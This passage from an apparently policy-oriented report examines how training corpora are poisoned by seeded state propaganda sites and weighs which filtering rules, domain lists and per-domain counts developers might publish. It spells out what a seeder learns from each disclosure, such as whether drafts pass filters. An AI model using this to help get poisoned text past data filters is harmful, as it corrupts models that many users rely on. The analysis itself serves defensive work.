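Most measurements of seeded and state-controlled text in training data come from corpora that anyone can download. Li and colleagues counted state media pages in FineWeb, and Waight and colleagues traced scripted articles in CulturaX. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4's blocklist because both the list and the crawl behind it were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for the corpus behind GPT-6. Secret rules also prevent the owner of a wrongly flagged site from objecting, because the owner doesn't know about the penalty.

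Publishing the filtering rules could raise the price of seeding if it helps outsiders find networks before the next model is trained. In the cost model, the price is inversely proportional to the share of networks that nobody finds. If public filters cut the price of seeding through new sites to a third, outsiders would have to cut the share of undiscovered networks to a third, for example from 60 to 20 percent, to restore the original price.

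Publishing a corpus may not help people find many new campaigns. VIGINUM and journalists exposed the best-known campaigns by studying live websites, without access to any developer's corpus, and anyone can already search Common Crawl's index. An open corpus mainly adds knowledge of which pages got past the filters, which helps the developer improve its pipeline.

### What developers disclose now

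Graf and colleagues point out that the developers of OLMo, DCLM and FineWeb disclose their exact data sources and share the tools they used to curate them. HalfLife's estimates for Dolma 3 would have been impossible without those tools.

The leading commercial developers reveal far less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) lists Common Crawl, OpenAI's own crawler, partners, users and synthetic data among the sources. It states that OpenAI filtered the data "for quality and safety" but mentions neither poisoning nor coordinated campaigns. The only list of websites it names is the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets, which OpenAI uses as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude.

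OpenAI published this summary because the European Union's AI Act requires one for every general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it has to contain:

| Subject | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Websites the company crawled itself | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content; for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower |
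| Large public datasets, such as Common Crawl | Name and link, and the general approach to selection if the company used only part |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Exact mix of sources | Nothing |
| Filtering | A general description of measures against illegal content, but not of how the company selects data |

A full list of domain names would help outsiders find bulk campaigns. Most domains supply little text, so one with thousands of articles would probably be in the top tenth by amount of text. But the list covers only websites the company crawled itself, so if Pravda pages arrived through Common Crawl, the company has to name only Common Crawl.

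The domain rule is also vague. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reports uncertainty over whether the 10 percent applies to text, images and other content separately or together. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the template for replacing the group's proposal, a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each type of content. Weights would help defend against seeding because an unweighted list doesn't show how much each domain contributed.

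Companies have hardly followed the rule so far. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. OpenAI's September summary still gives only categories, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions math sites, document sharing sites and domain endings such as .com.

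The lab also found that most providers mention Common Crawl without saying which releases they used. The release matters for seeding because the number of Pravda articles in Common Crawl grew sharply within a year.

The AI Accountability Lab grades companies' public summaries of their training content on its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It uses a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) that scores up to 242 details. The open developers Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have top transparency grades of A+ and A, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and Claude Opus 5 a C. These grades mostly reflect how well a company completed the template. Bria AI got a B+ even though its summary reveals relatively little, because it trained only on licensed data and the template asks few questions about such data.

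Disclosure may improve now that companies face penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But even full compliance would not reveal the filtering rules, because the Commission chose to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

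California's law is no stricter on this point. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law requires only high-level summaries and that xAI asked a federal appeals court in November to stop the state from enforcing it against the company.

### Publishing part of it

A developer can publish information about its corpus without releasing its filters. Different kinds of disclosure help outsiders and seeders to different degrees:

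| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | What a seeder learns |
|---|---|---|
| Working filters with their cutoffs | Measure errors for any kind of text | Within seconds, whether a draft passes |
| List of trusted hosts | Check it for bias | Which sites are worth buying or getting links from |
| List of campaign domains | Object to mistakes | Which domains to abandon |
| Number of pages from each domain | Look for campaigns and missing sites | Months later, which sites got in |
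| Rules on caps and changes of ownership | Find out how a site will be treated | Little that is cheap to exploit |

A sensible default is to publish the last two, along with error rates for each language, and to show the rest only to auditors. Withholding the rest is a greater loss for a developer of open models, because other researchers could no longer rebuild its corpus. Such a developer could release its ordinary quality filters and keep only the defenses against campaigns private.

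A developer could publish its filtering methods but not its cutoffs or seed lists. Site owners would learn what kinds of rule apply to them, and a seeder would have to guess how strict the rules are. But nobody else could reproduce the results, and a biased seed list could go unnoticed for years.

A developer can randomize the filter's cutoffs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) formally justifies randomizing, and *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) explains that an attacker gains less on average when the exact rule is uncertain. Suppose a developer replaces a cutoff of 0.5 with a random one between 0.4 and 0.6 for each page. A seeded page that scores 0.51 then passes 55 percent of the time instead of always. This does little to stop someone who publishes 10,000 such pages, since about 5,500 still get through, and a genuine page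 that scores 0.55 now has a 25 percent chance of removal. Drawing one cutoff per operator would put a seeder's whole network at risk at once, but would expose an honest publisher's pages to the same risk.

A developer could delay release by publishing each set of filters only after replacing it. Outsiders could then check old results, though too late to help sites that the filters wrongly removed. The delay protects the developer only if the new filters differ from the old ones. Dolma 3 uses the same cutoff for identifying English as RefinedWeb did in 2023, so a two-year delay would not have hidden that cutoff. Pages written to pass the old filters also stay online for later crawls.

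Developers could give auditors access to the corpus and filtering rules without making either public. Auditors could then search the corpus for known campaigns, inspect the seed list and measure false positives. The public would have to trust the auditors' judgment, and a small team could not read every language in the corpus. The auditors would also need permission to publish unfavorable results, because otherwise their access would reassure people without telling them about any problems found.

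The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a particular domain. This would help honest site owners and take little effort. But a seeder normally holds the rights to the pages on its own sites, so it could ask too, and a reliable answer would show whether a site got past the filter. Limiting owners to one answer per domain for each new model would slow seeders down, though an operator with 200 domains could still learn a lot.

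**Developers should share lists of campaign domains.** Other companies could then remove a campaign's text, such as text from the false fronts OpenAI exposed, without discovering the campaign themselves. But mistakes would spread too. If five developers each had a 2 percent chance of wrongly excluding a site, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five would exclude it is about 3 in a billion. If all five automatically followed a shared list with the same error rate, the chance would be 2 percent. Each entry should therefore include its evidence and an expiry date, and each developer should review it before acting on it. Operators will probably learn which domains are listed, but secrecy would add little because they can replace a domain for about $20.
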